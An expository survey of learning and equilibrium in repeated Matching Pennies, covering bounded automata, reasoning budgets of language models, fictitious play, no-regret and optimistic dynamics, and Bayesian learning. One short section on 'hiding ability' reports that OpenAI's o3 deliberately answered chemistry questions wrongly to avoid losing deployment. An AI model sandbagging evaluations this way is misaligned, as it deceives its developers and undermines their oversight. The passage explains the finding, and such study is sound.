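Gilboa and Samet prove that in any repeated zero-sum game, the unlimited player can hold the automaton's long-run payoff to what its owner could have guaranteed anyway. For a deterministic automaton in Matching Pennies, that amount is 0, so a player who commits to one against an observing opponent loses in the long run.

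Randomness changes this. Fortnow and Whang show that some probabilistic automata have no best reply even in Matching Pennies, because for every strategy the opponent might use, another does better. An automaton that tosses a fair coin in every round wins half the rounds on average against any opponent. It is also simple, but opponents can't exploit it because they can't predict its moves, and its simplicity gives it no extra bargaining power.

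### Hiding ability

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse at a task than one could. The usual worry is that an AI system will sandbag in a test so that its developers underestimate it. In tests that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers to chemistry questions after reading that a high score would keep it from being deployed. The model was responding to its testers in this case, rather than playing against an opponent.

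Having a smaller reasoning budget is different from under-performing on purpose. A model with a small budget may do as well as it can within that budget and score lower because it has less time to work. Under-performing on purpose may take a lot of computation, because the model often has to find the right answer in order to avoid it. In Matching Pennies, an extreme case, a player must predict the opponent just as well to lose every round as to win every round.

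Under-use in Li and Deng's model isn't the same as poor performance either, since a player who shortens a block to fit the opponent's can win every round. A low score and low effort are separate facts about an agent, and neither alone shows an intention to deceive.

### Who decides how much an agent computes?

Li and Deng's players choose their own block length. For language models, several parties may influence the equivalent choice. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more computation. Developers and researchers measure its length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.

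Users can often choose a model's level of effort. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) compares low, medium and high settings for two OpenAI models that played tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent.

| Model | Effort | Share of moves that were optimal | Tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | low | 76% | 351 |
| GPT-5 mini | high | 92% | 1,899 |
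| GPT-5 nano | low | 73% | 1,055 |
| GPT-5 nano | high | 88% | 7,248 |

Higher effort improved play by about 15 percentage points but used five to seven times as many tokens. A user who pays by the token may reasonably decide that the improvement isn't worth the price, as White does in the chess example.

The company that runs the model may also decide how much computation to use. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) point out that GPT-5 adjusts its depth of reasoning through automatic routing, and that users pay for all the tokens a model generates, including reasoning they never see. This gives providers a motive to compute more than users need.

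In the paper's example, a provider can answer medical questions at a low setting, which is 70 per cent accurate and costs it $0.25, or a high setting, which is 90 per cent accurate and costs it $1. It charges users 25 per cent more than its costs. A user who values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02 gets $1.40 worth for about $0.31 at the low setting, and $1.80 worth for $1.25 at the high setting. The low setting is better for the user, but the provider makes four times as much profit from the high setting, and can choose it without losing the user if its competitors offer a worse deal.

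Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this market has an equilibrium in pure strategies. If providers change their settings one at a time, and only when it increases their profit, they reach an equilibrium after finitely many changes. The proof uses a potential function, which assigns each combination of settings a number that rises whenever a provider makes a profitable change. There are finitely many combinations, so the number can't keep rising, and the changes must stop. Ben-Sasson and colleagues had shown that if a game has a potential that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of the player who switches strategy, it still has a potential after strategy costs are added.

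A potential function assigns each cell of the payoff table a number that rises whenever a player makes a profitable switch. Matching Pennies can't have one, because its profitable switches lead round the table and back to the starting cell, which would then have to have a higher number than it started with. Competing for customers is a different kind of game, so competition over how much to compute can settle down without any randomness.

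An equilibrium may still be wasteful. Artola Velasco and colleagues measured the accuracy and token use of open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, and simulated a market in which each provider offered one of them. They found the market up to 19 per cent inefficient when they compared the total benefit to users and providers in equilibrium with the best possible total. The providers are hypothetical, so the figure isn't evidence of how real companies set effort.

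The model itself can reason for longer on some questions than on others within the same setting, but it doesn't always do this well. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Su and colleagues that models often misjudge how hard a problem is and don't reason for long enough on hard ones.

Researchers can train agents to choose better how much to compute. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), Orenstein, Chen and colleagues observe that designers usually fix how an agent computes and never show it how much computation it uses. They trained agents on Atari games and let them choose how long to hold each action before deciding again. An agent could make between 1.5 and 12 decisions a second. Each decision reduced its reward by a fixed amount, based on the average reward per decision of a standard agent.

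The agents that could choose how often to make decisions averaged 3.6 a second, while the standard agent always made 12. With the same total amount of computing in training, they also scored higher on 75 per cent of the games. They adjusted their pace to the game and the moment, and the size of the penalty for computing affected how much they computed. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to compute less when computing is penalized. But nothing in these games tries to exploit an agent that makes fewer decisions, so the experiment doesn't test computing less as a move against an opponent.

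Experiments with language models in strategic games come closer. *GENSTRAT* (2026) compares variants of the same model with different thinking budgets on the same deals and against the same opponents. The researchers chose the budgets, so the models couldn't adjust them to the opponent. The study also tells models what strategy a programmed opponent is using, but doesn't test whether they could work it out over repeated play. The researchers used another model to score the reasoning behind 9,778 moves. More reasoning about private information and more planning went with better results in the games that called for them, but more reasoning about the opponent did not.

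*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can adjust to how deeply an opponent thinks. A level-0 opponent plays a simple starting strategy, and an opponent at each higher level plays the best reply to the level below. The models face opponents from level 0 to level 9. In one condition they read a description of the opponent's reasoning, and in the other they see only samples of its past actions. The correct answer is always one level above the opponent, so a model that faces a shallow opponent should use a shallow strategy even if it can reason further.

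That is the nearest equivalent to Li and Deng's under-use. But a shallow strategy may not take less computation, since the model may have to reason at length to work out its opponent's level. None of these studies shows an agent raising or lowering its computing effort in response to an opponent.

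## Learning by adjusting one's strategy

Li and Deng's model has no rule for how players adjust their strategies. Researchers on learning in games study where such rules lead. The players in their models can usually randomise, so Matching Pennies has its fair-coin equilibrium, but the players may not find it.

### Fictitious play

The oldest of these rules is fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1951 as a way to solve zero-sum games. Each player chooses the best reply to how often the opponent has played each move so far. The table shows what happens in Matching Pennies if both players break ties by choosing heads (H) over tails (T).

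| Rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner | Player 1's heads so far | Player 2's heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2–3 | H | T | 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4–6 | T | T | 1 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 7–10 | T | H | 2 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 11–15 | H | H | 1 | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| 16–21 | H | T | 2 | 14 of 21 | 10 of 21 |

Play cycles through the four cells of the payoff table, staying in each cell one round longer than in the one before. After 100 stays, or 5,050 rounds, player 1 has played heads 49 per cent of the time and player 2 exactly half the time. If they mixed in those proportions, player 2 could gain only about 0.01 by switching to always playing heads, and player 1 could gain nothing by switching. With the proportions after ten rounds, player 2 could have gained 0.2 in the same way.

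The players' current choices are far from fair coin flips. In the 100 rounds ending at round 5,050, they repeat the same pair of actions, and the same player wins every time. These streaks keep getting longer, and anyone who knows the players' learning rule can predict every move.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average play under fictitious play approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) notes that her proof also limits how slow this can be. If the players have *m* and *n* actions, the amount they could gain by deviating from average play shrinks at least as fast as *t*^(−1/(*m* + *n* − 2)) after *t* rounds. In Matching Pennies this rate is *t*^(−1/2), so halving the bound on the possible gain takes four times as many rounds. If each player has ten actions, the rate is *t*^(−1/18),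 and halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is *t*^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this for players who may break each tie in whatever way slows them down most. In their example, a version of Matching Pennies with *n* actions, the rate can be as slow as *t*^(−1/*n*). But with a fixed rule for ties, the rate in these games is again *t*^(−1/2), so a weaker form of the conjecture still seemed plausible.

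*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved the weaker form too, with a ten-action game that has no ties after the first round and a rate of *t*^(−1/3). The game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and each time play enters a copy, it continues as if it had just started. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proved that the exponent can be as close to zero as we like. For every whole number *k* of 2 or more, it gives a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions per player and a rate of *t*^(−1/*k*). With *k* = 10, each player has 116 actions, and halving the possible gain takes about 1,024 times as many rounds.

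*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) constructs games with many equilibria in which average play approaches the set of equilibria but never settles on one. Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, so average play settles on it.

### Low regret and average play

An opponent who knows that a player is using fictitious play can win every round. At least one of the constant actions, "always heads" or "always tails", would have won the player at least half of those rounds. A player's regret is the payoff of the best constant action in hindsight minus the payoff the player actually got, so in this case the regret after *T* rounds is at least *T*/2.

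A "no-regret" rule keeps regret per round close to zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Good rules keep total regret over *T* rounds on the order of √*T*. If both players use such rules in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches equilibrium. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) starts from this well-known result.

The proof is short. Let *w*(*p*, *q*) be the probability that player 1 wins when player 1 plays heads with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*. Let *p̄* and *q̄* be the averages of the players' probabilities over *T* rounds, and let *W* be player 1's average payoff. Because *w* changes linearly with *q*, a constant strategy *p* would have earned *w*(*p*, *q̄*) per round. The players' regrets *R*₁ and *R*₂ therefore satisfy

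*R*₁/*T* = max over *p* of *w*(*p*, *q̄*) − *W*,

*R*₂/*T* = *W* − min over *q* of *w*(*p̄*, *q*).

When we add these, *W* cancels:

(*R*₁ + *R*₂)/*T* = max over *p* of *w*(*p*, *q̄*) − min over *q* of *w*(*p̄*, *q*).

The right-hand side, called the duality gap, is the total that the two players could gain by deviating, one at a time, from (*p̄*, *q̄*). If each player's regret is 50 after 10,000 rounds, neither could gain more than 0.01, so average play is a 0.01-equilibrium.

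The result involves only the averages *p̄* and *q̄*, so the players' strategies need not settle down and could swing widely in every round.

### Why current play can spiral outwards

A gradient learner changes its strategy a little at a time, in whichever direction would raise its payoff. Suppose each player can see the probability that the other used in the last round. As in *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011), let *a* be player 1's probability of heads minus 1/2, and *b* the same for player 2. Player 1 then wins with probability

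1/2 + 2*ab*.

Player 1's payoff rises by 2*b* for each unit of *a*, and player 2's payoff falls by 2*a* for each unit of *b*. Let *s* be the learning rate multiplied by this factor of 2. If both players take a step at the same time, then

new *a* = *a* + *sb*,

new *b* = *b* − *sa*.

When we square these and add them, the terms in *ab* cancel, which leaves

(new *a*)² + (new *b*)² = (1 + *s*²)(*a*² + *b*²).

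The players therefore get further from equilibrium in every round. With *s* = 0.1, *a*² + *b*² grows by 1 per cent a round and doubles in about 70 rounds. The pair also circles the fair-coin point about once every 63 rounds. If the players start at 51 and 50 per cent heads, one of them reaches a pure strategy after about 800 rounds.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With *s* = 0.01, doubling takes about 6,900 rounds. Shrinking the steps over time doesn't bring the players closer either, because 1 + *s*² is above 1 for every *s*. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000) note in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* that if gradient learners' strategies converge, they must converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in Matching Pennies is the point the learners are moving away from.

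Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, studied what happens after the spiral reaches the edge. In their version, each player keeps a running total of all the steps so far and plays the probability between 0 and 1 nearest to that total. Unless they start at equilibrium, both players randomise in only finitely many rounds. In all later rounds, at least one of them plays heads or tails with certainty.

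Average play still converges to the fair coin, because each player's regret grows only as √*T*. Regret grows this slowly for much the same reason as in fictitious play. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* shows that each turn around the equilibrium adds a constant amount to the distance between the running totals and the equilibrium, and that the time a turn takes is proportional to that distance. Turns therefore get longer, so the number completed after *T* rounds grows only as √*T*, and regret grows with that number. Bailey and Piliouras also give an example in Matching Pennies where regret does grow as √*T*.

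The outward drift comes from taking steps of finite size. If the players adjust continuously instead, they can circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. The best-known continuous rule is replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how much more it earns than the average. In Matching Pennies,

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1),

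d*q*/d*t* = −*q*(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1).

The product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) stays constant under these equations, so the pair (*p*, *q*) moves round a closed curve. If player 1 starts at 70 per cent heads and player 2 at 50 per cent, both probabilities swing between 30 and 70 per cent forever.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) extended this to a large family of continuous-time learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". These rules favour the actions that have earned the most so far, with a penalty that stops the player from jumping straight to the best one. In any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different penalties.

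The same learners have such low regret that their total regret never exceeds a constant, however long they play. Their average play therefore approaches equilibrium quickly. So low regret is no evidence that two learners have stopped changing their strategies.

Multiplicative weights is the round-by-round version of replicator dynamics. After each round, a player multiplies the weight on each action by e^(η × that action's payoff), then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Near the fair-coin point, this is almost the same as the gradient rule with *s* = η/2, so the closed curve becomes an outward spiral.

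Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that multiplicative weights moves away from any equilibrium that uses every action, even if the players have different or shrinking step sizes. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, proved that with any constant step size, play approaches the edge of the strategy space, where some action has probability zero. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, found that players also drift away from equilibrium when they learn from randomly drawn actions instead of exact probabilities.

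### Rules that settle round by round

Small changes to the gradient rule can make the spiral turn inwards. The table compares three updates for player 1 in Matching Pennies. Player 2 uses the same update as player 1, with *a* and *b* swapped and the sign of *s* reversed.

| New *a* | *a*² + *b*² changes each round by a factor of | With *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *sb* | 1 + *s*² | doubles in about 70 rounds |
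| *a* + *s*(2*b* − previous *b*) | about 1 − *s*² | halves in about 68 rounds |
| 0.99*a* + *sb* | 0.99² + *s*² | halves in about 70 rounds |

The second update, called "optimistic", is based on the assumption that *b* will change by the same amount in the coming round as it did in the last. If the players could respond to each other's next strategies instead of their current ones, each round would divide *a*² + *b*² by 1 + *s*² instead of multiplying it by that factor. They can't see the next strategies, but guessing them from the latest change works nearly as well.

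Researchers call it "last-iterate" convergence when the players' current strategies converge. Earlier work had proved this for optimistic gradient steps with no limits on the players' choices. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) extended the result to an optimistic version of multiplicative weights, where choices must be probabilities. With this method, the players' strategies converge to the equilibrium of a zero-sum game if that equilibrium is unique.

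How long this takes depends on the game. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that if a game has a unique equilibrium that uses every action, the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially with small enough steps. But in the worst case the exponent contains a factor of about e^(−1/δ), where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. This factor is about 0.14 when δ is 1/2, as in Matching Pennies, and about 0.00005 when δ is 0.1.

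The slowdown happens because a player who almost never uses an action barely changes that action's probability in response to payoffs. For any number of rounds, there is a two-action game in which optimistic multiplicative weights is still far from equilibrium after that many rounds when both players start with equal probabilities on their actions. The rule does about as well as it can in Matching Pennies, so results from that game may make it look more dependable than it is.

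The third update in the table pulls each player 1 per cent of the way back to 1/2 in every round, which more than cancels the outward drift. This is a simple form of regularisation, which lowers the players' payoffs for extreme strategies. The pull leads to the equilibrium in Matching Pennies because the equilibrium is also 1/2. If the equilibrium were at 10 per cent heads, a constant pull towards 50 per cent would leave the players between the two.

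*Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) explains that regularised learners therefore generally settle at an approximate equilibrium, and that the strength of the pull needs careful adjustment. One solution is to pull towards a reference strategy and update that strategy from time to time. The paper avoids regularisation by using BNN dynamics, the continuous version of Nash's revision rule. These dynamics bring players steadily closer to the fair-coin point, without first moving them away from it.

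In regret matching, a player chooses actions in proportion to how much it regrets not having used them. The standard improved version fails to settle in one game with just three actions per player. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that a modified version settles on a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

Most of these results assume that players know exactly what each action would have earned on average, which is a strong assumption for an agent that sees only its own wins and losses. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2026) proves that when players see only their own payoffs and can't communicate, the duality gap of current play can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than *T*^(−1/4). For average play, the usual rate is *T*^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, a gap of 0.01 would take about 10,000 rounds for average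 play and 100 million for current play.

Seeing the opponent's actions removes most of this difference. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) gives a rule for players who see their own payoffs and the opponent's actions. With *d* actions per player, the gap after *t* rounds is about √(*d*/*t*), apart from logarithmic factors, and no rule can do substantially better. With high probability, the guarantee holds in all rounds simultaneously, so the players don't need to decide in advance when to stop. Whether agents can settle within a realistic number of rounds may therefore depend more on what they can see than on how much they can compute.

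### When one learner remembers more

The learners described so far adjust their probabilities over time, but their action in each round doesn't depend on what the opponent did in the previous one. *Memory Asymmetry Creates Heteroclinic Orbits to Nash Equilibrium* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2023) compares learners with and without memory of the previous round in Matching Pennies. Two learners without memory circle the equilibrium, as in replicator dynamics. Two learners with the same memory move away from it. When only one remembers the previous round, they converge to the equilibrium.

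The clearest case is one where player 1 remembers only player 2's last action. Let player 1 play heads with probability *u* after player 2 played heads, and with probability *v* after player 2 played tails. Player 2 has no memory and plays heads with probability 1/2 + *b*. In the long run, player 1 wins with probability

1/2 + (*u* + *v* − 1)*b* + 2(*u* − *v*)*b*².

Suppose *u* is 0.8, *v* is 0.2 and player 2 plays heads 70 per cent of the time. Player 2's last action was probably heads, so player 1 will probably play heads, and player 2 will probably play heads again. Player 1 wins 54.8 per cent of rounds. If player 2 favours tails by the same amount, player 1 wins just as often.

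The last term in the formula is a loss for player 2, and whenever *u* is larger than *v*, it grows as player 2 moves away from 1/2 in either direction. This has the same effect as regularisation, except that the penalty comes from the opponent. Fujimoto and colleagues say it gives the other player's payoff "strict concavity", meaning that the payoff curves downwards on both sides of its peak.

Player 1 also learns to make *u* larger than *v*. A small increase in *u* adds 4*b*² more per unit to player 1's payoff than the same increase in *v*, so *u* rises relative to *v* unless player 2 is exactly at 1/2. If player 1 starts with *v* above *u*, the players first move away from equilibrium and then turn back.

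*Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2025) uses this argument to prove that player 2's strategy converges to a fair coin in Matching Pennies from any starting point. Their 2023 proof covered only starting points near the equilibrium, for a player who remembers both players' last actions. Memory gives player 1 no lasting advantage here, because no strategy can exploit an opponent who plays like a fair coin.

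Both proofs assume very slow, continuous learning from exact long-run payoffs. Convergence is still a conjecture for zero-sum games in general. In simulations of three games with four actions per player, player 2 reached an equilibrium strategy in two of the games. In the third, player 1 settled on a strategy but player 2 never did.

### Unequal memory and unequal capacity

Making two equal players unequal can stabilise play both in Fujimoto and colleagues' model and in Li and Deng's theorem for agents that must use their full capacity, but for almost opposite reasons. Li and Deng's agents are stable when neither can line its sequence up with the other's, so neither can exploit the other. In Fujimoto and colleagues' model, play settles because player 1 exploits player 2, which teaches player 2 to stop being predictable.

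The two results also differ in what happens when players may use less than their full capacity. In Li and Deng's model, the equilibrium in Matching Pennies disappears once agents may play shorter blocks. In the memory model, player 1 can always ignore its memory by setting *u* equal to *v*, but learning moves it away from that choice whenever player 2 is unbalanced.

The players are also unequal in different ways. Li and Deng's agents, which stand for language models with fixed weights, differ in block length and observe nothing. Fujimoto and colleagues' players revise their strategies continuously, and one can observe the other. A system with more memory might have either advantage, but neither theorem would follow from the other.

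The most important difference is that Fujimoto and colleagues' players can randomise. The fair-coin equilibrium exists whether or not their memories are equal, and memory affects only whether they reach it. The gradient learners also have this equilibrium and could hold it by tossing coins, but they spiral away from it. If they switch to optimistic updates, they settle there, even though the game and their computing power are unchanged. In Li and Deng's game with shorter blocks allowed, no learning rule could lead the players to an equilibrium, because at every pair of sequences one of them could still gain 1/3 or more by switching.

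## Learning by predicting the opponent

Gradient learners adjust their own strategies without trying to work out the opponent's. An agent that can read a transcript of earlier rounds can also form beliefs about how the opponent chooses, update them after each round and play the best reply. Fictitious play is a simple form of this. Later models allow much richer beliefs, but their results for Matching Pennies are mostly negative.

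### When prediction leads to equilibrium

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and see each other's actions. Each player starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the strategies the opponent might use. A strategy can specify a response to every possible record of play, so a belief can include opponents who also learn. The players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and always play a best reply to them.

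For example, suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to play heads every time, play tails every time or toss a fair coin in each round. If player 2 opens with heads, player 1 can rule out "always tails", and "always heads" becomes twice as likely as the coin. After ten heads in a row, "always heads" is 1,024 times as likely as the coin.

The theorem requires each player's initial belief to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent actually uses. The players' forecasts then become accurate, and play eventually comes close to that of an equilibrium of the repeated game, roughly because two players who forecast correctly and play best replies have nothing to gain by changing strategy. In general, though, play need not become exactly that of an equilibrium. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) shows that it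 may stay far from every exact equilibrium while resembling approximate ones.

In repeated Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin in every round. Players who met Kalai and Lehrer's condition would therefore learn to play as if they were tossing fair coins, but the condition is difficult to meet.

### Why best replies spoil predictions

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers two players who both hold the three-strategy belief above. If both tossed coins, each belief would contain a grain of truth. But neither would keep tossing coins, because after seeing the opponent play heads once, a player would forecast another heads with probability 5/6 and expect to earn more from a fixed action than from a coin toss.

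The table shows one way the game can go when both players always play best replies and start with heads.

| Round | Player 1's forecast of heads | Player 1 plays | Player 2's forecast of heads | Player 2 plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | H | 50% | H | 1 |
| 2 | 83% | H | 83% | T | 2 |
| 3 | 50% | H | 90% | T | 2 |
| 4 | 50% | H | 94% | T | 2 |

After round 2, player 1 has seen player 2 play both sides, so a coin toss is the only strategy player 1 still considers possible for player 2. Player 1 expects to win half the time with either side and has no reason to stop playing heads. Player 2 correctly expects heads and plays tails forever. Player 1 loses every round after the first but remains certain that player 2 is tossing a coin, since a coin could produce any sequence of heads and tails.

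Player 1's list lacks the strategy player 2 is using, which is to play heads once and then the opposite of player 1's first action forever. We could add it, but Nachbar proves that longer lists have the same problem if they are "neutral". Roughly, a neutral list treats both players alike, does not depend on the payoffs, includes pure strategies, and includes trivial variants of every strategy on it, such as the same rule with heads and tails swapped. The list of all strategies that depend on at most the last ten rounds and the list of all strategies that a finite program can carry out are both neutral.

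Neutral lists fail in Matching Pennies because, for every pure strategy on player 1's list, player 2's list must include the strategy that plays the opposite after every record and so wins every round. If player 1 can learn to predict everything on player 2's list, player 1 can learn to predict this opponent and would do better to switch strategies than to keep losing. So no pure strategy on player 1's list is a best reply to player 1's belief. Randomising does not help, because if a mixture is a best reply, so is every pure strategy in it.

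If the list contains all strategies up to some limit on complexity, the best reply exceeds that limit. If the limit is raised, the best reply exceeds the new limit too. A list of all possible strategies would include the best reply, but no player could learn to predict every strategy on it. Whatever forecasting rule the player uses, some opponent plays tails whenever the rule gives heads a probability above 1/2, and heads otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least 1/2 in every round.

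Nachbar allows that learning could succeed if players begin with compatible beliefs, but this assumes much of the agreement that learning was supposed to explain. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) finds the same conflict in a large class of repeated games.

Nachbar points out that fictitious play, for example, is equivalent to Bayesian learning by an impatient player who thinks the opponent shows heads with some fixed, unknown probability. In Matching Pennies, each player comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin and never notices the other's lengthening streaks, although typically neither randomises at all.

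### Slightly uncertain payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, put no restrictions on what players believe or how they learn. They assume instead that neither player knows exactly how much the other values each outcome, such as winning an ice cream cone or a bag of chips.

Suppose player 1 confidently forecasts heads and so plays heads for certain. If player 2 forecasts well, player 2 expects this and plays tails, which makes player 1's forecast wrong. Any other pair of definite actions also makes one player's forecast wrong. For both forecasts to be good, at least one player must randomise.

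But a player who always maximises expected payoff randomises only when heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If player 1 values a match on heads at 1.02 and a match on tails at 1, this happens only when player 1 forecasts that the opponent will play heads with probability 1/2.02, or about 49.505 per cent. After any given number of rounds, there are finitely many possible records of play, so a forecasting rule can produce only finitely many forecasts. If the players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range before play begins, the probability that any of these forecasts equals the value that makes a player indifferent is zero.

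This argument covers players who care only about the present round. Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead, if the variation in payoffs is small enough. For almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", so some forecasts may still be accurate.

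The proof depends on players responding to even the smallest difference in expected payoff. With a forecast of 51 per cent heads, such a player chooses heads with certainty. A player who only slightly raised their probability of choosing heads would be much harder to exploit. Norman (2022) notes in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that a version of fictitious play with gradual, random responses converges to approximate equilibrium in repeated Matching Pennies. Norman also cites a 2015 proof by Yuichi Noguchi that suitable beliefs can lead players to approximate equilibrium in any finite game with slightly perturbed payoffs, if the players optimise only approximately and respond smoothly.

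Another solution is to construct a list of strategies that contains its own best replies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) do this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, using a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that lets programs predict each other's behaviour and their own. The list contains every computable strategy, along with best replies to every reasonable belief over the list. Bayesian players who share the oracle converge to an ε-equilibrium of a known repeated game, even when that equilibrium requires randomising. But a real program could only approximate the oracle, with no indication of how close the approximation was. Sharing the oracle also gives players in advance the agreement between beliefs that Nachbar's players lack.

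### Why Matching Pennies remains difficult

Norman argues that Nachbar asks too much of learners. In a coordination game where both players get 1 if their picks match and 0 otherwise, Nachbar's argument requires player 1 to be able to learn to predict an opponent who always mismatches, even though that opponent also gets 0 every round. Norman requires players to learn to predict only the play that their own best replies produce. If they can do this while playing nearly best replies throughout, their play eventually comes close to an approximate equilibrium.

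In many games this weaker requirement is compatible with best replies, but a problem remains in a class of games that Norman calls MM*. Two quantities define the class. The first is player 1's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 by mixing:

φ₁ = min over player 2's mixed strategies of (max over player 1's replies of player 1's payoff).

In a two-player game, this is also what player 1 can secure by mixing. The second is the most player 1 can get from a definite action if player 2 gives a best reply to it:

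Φ₁* = max over player 1's actions of (min over player 2's best replies of player 1's payoff).

A game is in MM* if Φ* is below φ for both players. The table compares Matching Pennies with the coordination game.

| Player 1's payoff | Matching Pennies | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Secured by mixing (φ₁) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads, if player 2 gives a best reply | 0 | 1 |
| Tails, if player 2 gives a best reply | 0 | 1 |
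| Best definite action (Φ₁*) | 0 | 1 |

Player 2 also has φ = 1/2 and Φ* = 0 in Matching Pennies, since player 1's best reply to any definite action is to match it. Matching Pennies is therefore in MM*. The coordination game is not, even though player 1's payoffs are the same in every cell of the two games, because an opponent who can predict player 1 wants to help in the coordination game and to harm in Matching Pennies.

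Norman proves that in MM* games, the conflict between prediction and best replies persists if players care little enough about later rounds. It also persists however patient players are if every nearly optimal strategy on the list always gives each action positive probability. Rock-paper-scissors is also in MM*, but coordination games in general are not.

### A convergence theorem for language models

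*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this theory to language models with no special training for games. Other researchers had found that language models do not reliably choose the best action given the probabilities they state. Kang therefore models them as "posterior samplers". A posterior sampler picks one hypothesis about the opponent at random, with probability equal to its current belief in that hypothesis, and plays a best reply to it.

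This reduces the agent's average payoff only slightly once the agent assigns most of its probability to one hypothesis. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average loss is at most the probability that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs would give different hypotheses. With two hypotheses at 90 and 10 per cent, this bound is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. At 99 and 1 per cent, it is about 0.02.

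Kang proves that if all agents sample in this way and carry out the plans they select, play eventually gets close to an ε-equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays close, for any ε above 0. The proof assumes that each agent chooses from a finite list of hypotheses that includes the opponent's true strategy (the grain of truth). It also assumes that the record of play eventually rules out every hypothesis that would call for a materially different reply. Finally, the game must not be in MM*. Kang says this last assumption excludes games without a pure-strategy equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors, and it also excludes Matching Pennies.

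The exclusion matters. In the experiments, Kang satisfies the other assumptions with lists of deterministic strategies. If two Matching Pennies players each had such a list and it included the opponent's actual strategy, each would eventually identify that strategy and win every round, which is impossible because only one player can win a round.

Kang also analyses a simpler method, in which each agent predicts the opponent's next action and plays the best reply to it. If all agents do this and their forecasts become accurate, they eventually play a pure-strategy equilibrium of the single-round game. Matching Pennies has none, so at least one agent's forecasts would never become accurate.

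The experiments used two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, in five games that each have a pure-strategy equilibrium. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game, and games about sales promotions, aid to someone who may stop working, and trade in goods of uncertain quality. Each game had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. Kang compared the model without reasoning, the model told to predict and then act, and posterior sampling. The table gives the range across the five games for rounds 190 to 200.

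| Share of rounds | No reasoning | Predict, then act | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with some equilibrium | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| On a specified cooperative path | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Consistent with some equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| On a specified cooperative path, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

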